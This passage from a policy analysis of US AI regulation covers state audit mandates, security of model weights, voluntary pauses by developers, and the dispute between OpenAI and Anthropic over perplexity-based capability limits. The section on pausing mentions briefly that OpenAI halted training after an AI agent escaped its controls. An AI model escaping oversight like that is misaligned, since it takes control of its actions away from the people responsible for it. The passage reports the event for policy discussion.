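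This kind of audit is easier to define than a safety test because the auditor mainly checks whether a company follows its own documents, but the audit is only as demanding as those documents.

One state's audit could still have national effects. A developer normally trains a model once and sells it everywhere, so an auditor working under Illinois law would examine much the same tests that matter in California and New York. Lawmakers estimate that the three states make up about 40% of the US AI market (Dougherty, 2026).

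The main risk is a shortage of auditors. The July 2025 draft of SB 53 delayed mandatory audits until 2030 because the auditing industry was "nascent", and Illinois has allowed two years less. The White House accord's promise of external auditors or evaluators should also increase demand before the legal duty starts. The few qualified firms will be hard to call independent if they get most of their income from a handful of clients.

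Industry resistance has defeated compulsory audits before. According to CSIS, New York dropped them from the RAISE Act after fierce opposition, much as California dropped them from SB 53. A pending Michigan bill includes them but is far from passing. A Massachusetts bill would only require developers to disclose whether they use outside assessors.

The estimate of about one year is for when the duty starts in Illinois. The first penalty will probably take longer, perhaps until 2029 or 2030, because an auditor has to finish a report and the Attorney General has to act on it.

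### Security of model weights

Almost everyone agrees that developers should protect their model weights, but no American law sets a minimum standard. The think tank CSIS found security measures in eight of the nine sets of rules it compared. The exception, which CSIS found surprising, was a proposal Anthropic wrote for legislators.

The EU's duty of "adequate" cybersecurity goes further but is vague. A precise rule would need something like the payment card standard. It also could not require protection against the most capable state hackers, which RAND considers out of reach for now.

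All the leading developers say they protect their model weights, but outsiders can hardly check, and publishing the details would help thieves. The most practical solution is an auditor bound to secrecy, so enforcing this practice probably depends on the audits in Illinois working reasonably well.

OpenAI's request to California includes stronger security rules during development, so at least one large developer would accept some kind of minimum. The company says its security improvements caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", which suggests that developers that have not yet paid for similar protection would have a strong reason to resist such rules or ask for more time.

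The range assumes that an industry or government body takes one to three years to write a usable standard and that a legislature takes another two or three to adopt it, about as long as Minnesota took with the payment card standard. A publicized theft of a frontier model's weights could speed this up, as the TJX breach did in Minnesota.

### Pausing when safeguards fall short

Developers have paused more often in 2026 than their weakened promises suggest. Altman said the July break-in forced OpenAI to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In August, the company stopped some internal work on a model called Astra until it had stronger security controls, and in September it paused training and testing of its most capable models after an agent escaped. Anthropic held back new releases in November.

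No law required any of these pauses, and each company decided when to end its own. Outsiders can see that a release is late, but they usually have to take a company's word that it has stopped training.

It is also hard to say in advance what should trigger a pause. Someone has to judge whether the safeguards are adequate, and if the law leaves that judgment to the developer, the duty adds little to the developer's own policy. A meaningful duty probably has to wait until outside testing is established, so the range starts at five years.

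Legislators have mostly avoided shutdown requirements since SB 1047 failed. CSIS reports that none of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York requires developers to be able to shut a model down completely. California's November recommendations would revive the idea. A court hearing one of the states' lawsuits against OpenAI could also order a halt, but the order would bind only that company.

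Support for limiting the pace of AI development is growing inside the industry. In July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). OpenAI has called for shared standards on "when development should slow or stop". Amodei's outline for a federal law includes speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. But any such law passed before 2029 would need the signature of Trump, who told reporters that AI companies should police themselves.

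### Capability limits and the dispute over perplexity

The newest proposal for a shared norm on pausing dates from 30 November 2026, when Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. As Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that ignored it. On Abbott and colleagues' scale, the proposal has no obligation and no delegation, and its only possible source of precision is perplexity, the measure it favours.

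Perplexity describes how well a model predicts text. At each step the model gives a probability to every possible next fragment of a word or symbol. Its loss is the average of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability it gave to the fragment that actually came next, and

perplexity = *e*^loss

OpenAI measures this on private code that it keeps out of training. Its loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.76 when its models began to solve open mathematical problems, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). Perplexity therefore fell from about 2.7 to 2.1. The older model's uncertainty was roughly equivalent to choosing between 2.7 equally likely continuations, and the newer one's to choosing between 2.1.

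Perplexity is an attractive basis for a rule because it is a single number that falls steadily as models improve. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz considers it a good candidate for one measure among several and quotes a METR employee who prefers it to measuring computing power alone.

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He calls loss an excellent research tool but argues that it misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push companies towards other kinds of training. The measure covers only pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, and not reinforcement learning, the later stage that rewards a model for successful answers.

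The Rupture Brief reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. A company that had reached its limit could therefore keep making its models more capable without changing its loss. Companies also test on their own private code, so a loss of 0.76 at OpenAI is not comparable to 0.76 at Anthropic. A company could also choose harder test code, which would make a strong model look weaker.

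A cap might still slow progress. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov found that among models whose weights anyone can download, capabilities at the same perplexity rose about half as fast as at the leading edge. This suggests that a cap could at most halve the pace. Ivanov doubts that the result applies neatly to the leading companies, especially if a cap made them put all their effort into later training. Even so, it suggests that Kaplan's objection is a reason to add a second measure rather than abandon limits.

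The disagreement makes a law much less likely soon. Safety frameworks became law quickly because the companies' documents were similar, so legislators could copy the common parts. Here there is no common text, and each developer has a reason to favour the measure that restricts it least. If a state set a limit based on perplexity anyway and accused a company of crossing it, the company could quote Kaplan's article in its defence.

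Lawmakers sometimes adopt imperfect measures. Three states use a threshold of 10²⁶ computing operations, though few people think it marks the exact point where a model becomes dangerous. That threshold mainly determines which companies have to write a framework and file reports, so a mistake means some extra paperwork for a company. A capability limit would determine which companies have to stop training, so a mistake could force a company out of the industry or let a dangerous model through.

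A neutral body could settle part of the dispute by keeping a secret test text and scoring every company's models on it. The companies would also need to agree on a measure of what later training adds. Kaplan says he is eager to collaborate on shared measures. If the main developers settled on a test and a first limit during 2027, legislators could copy them, and a duty to pause could arrive near the early end of the five-to-ten-year range.
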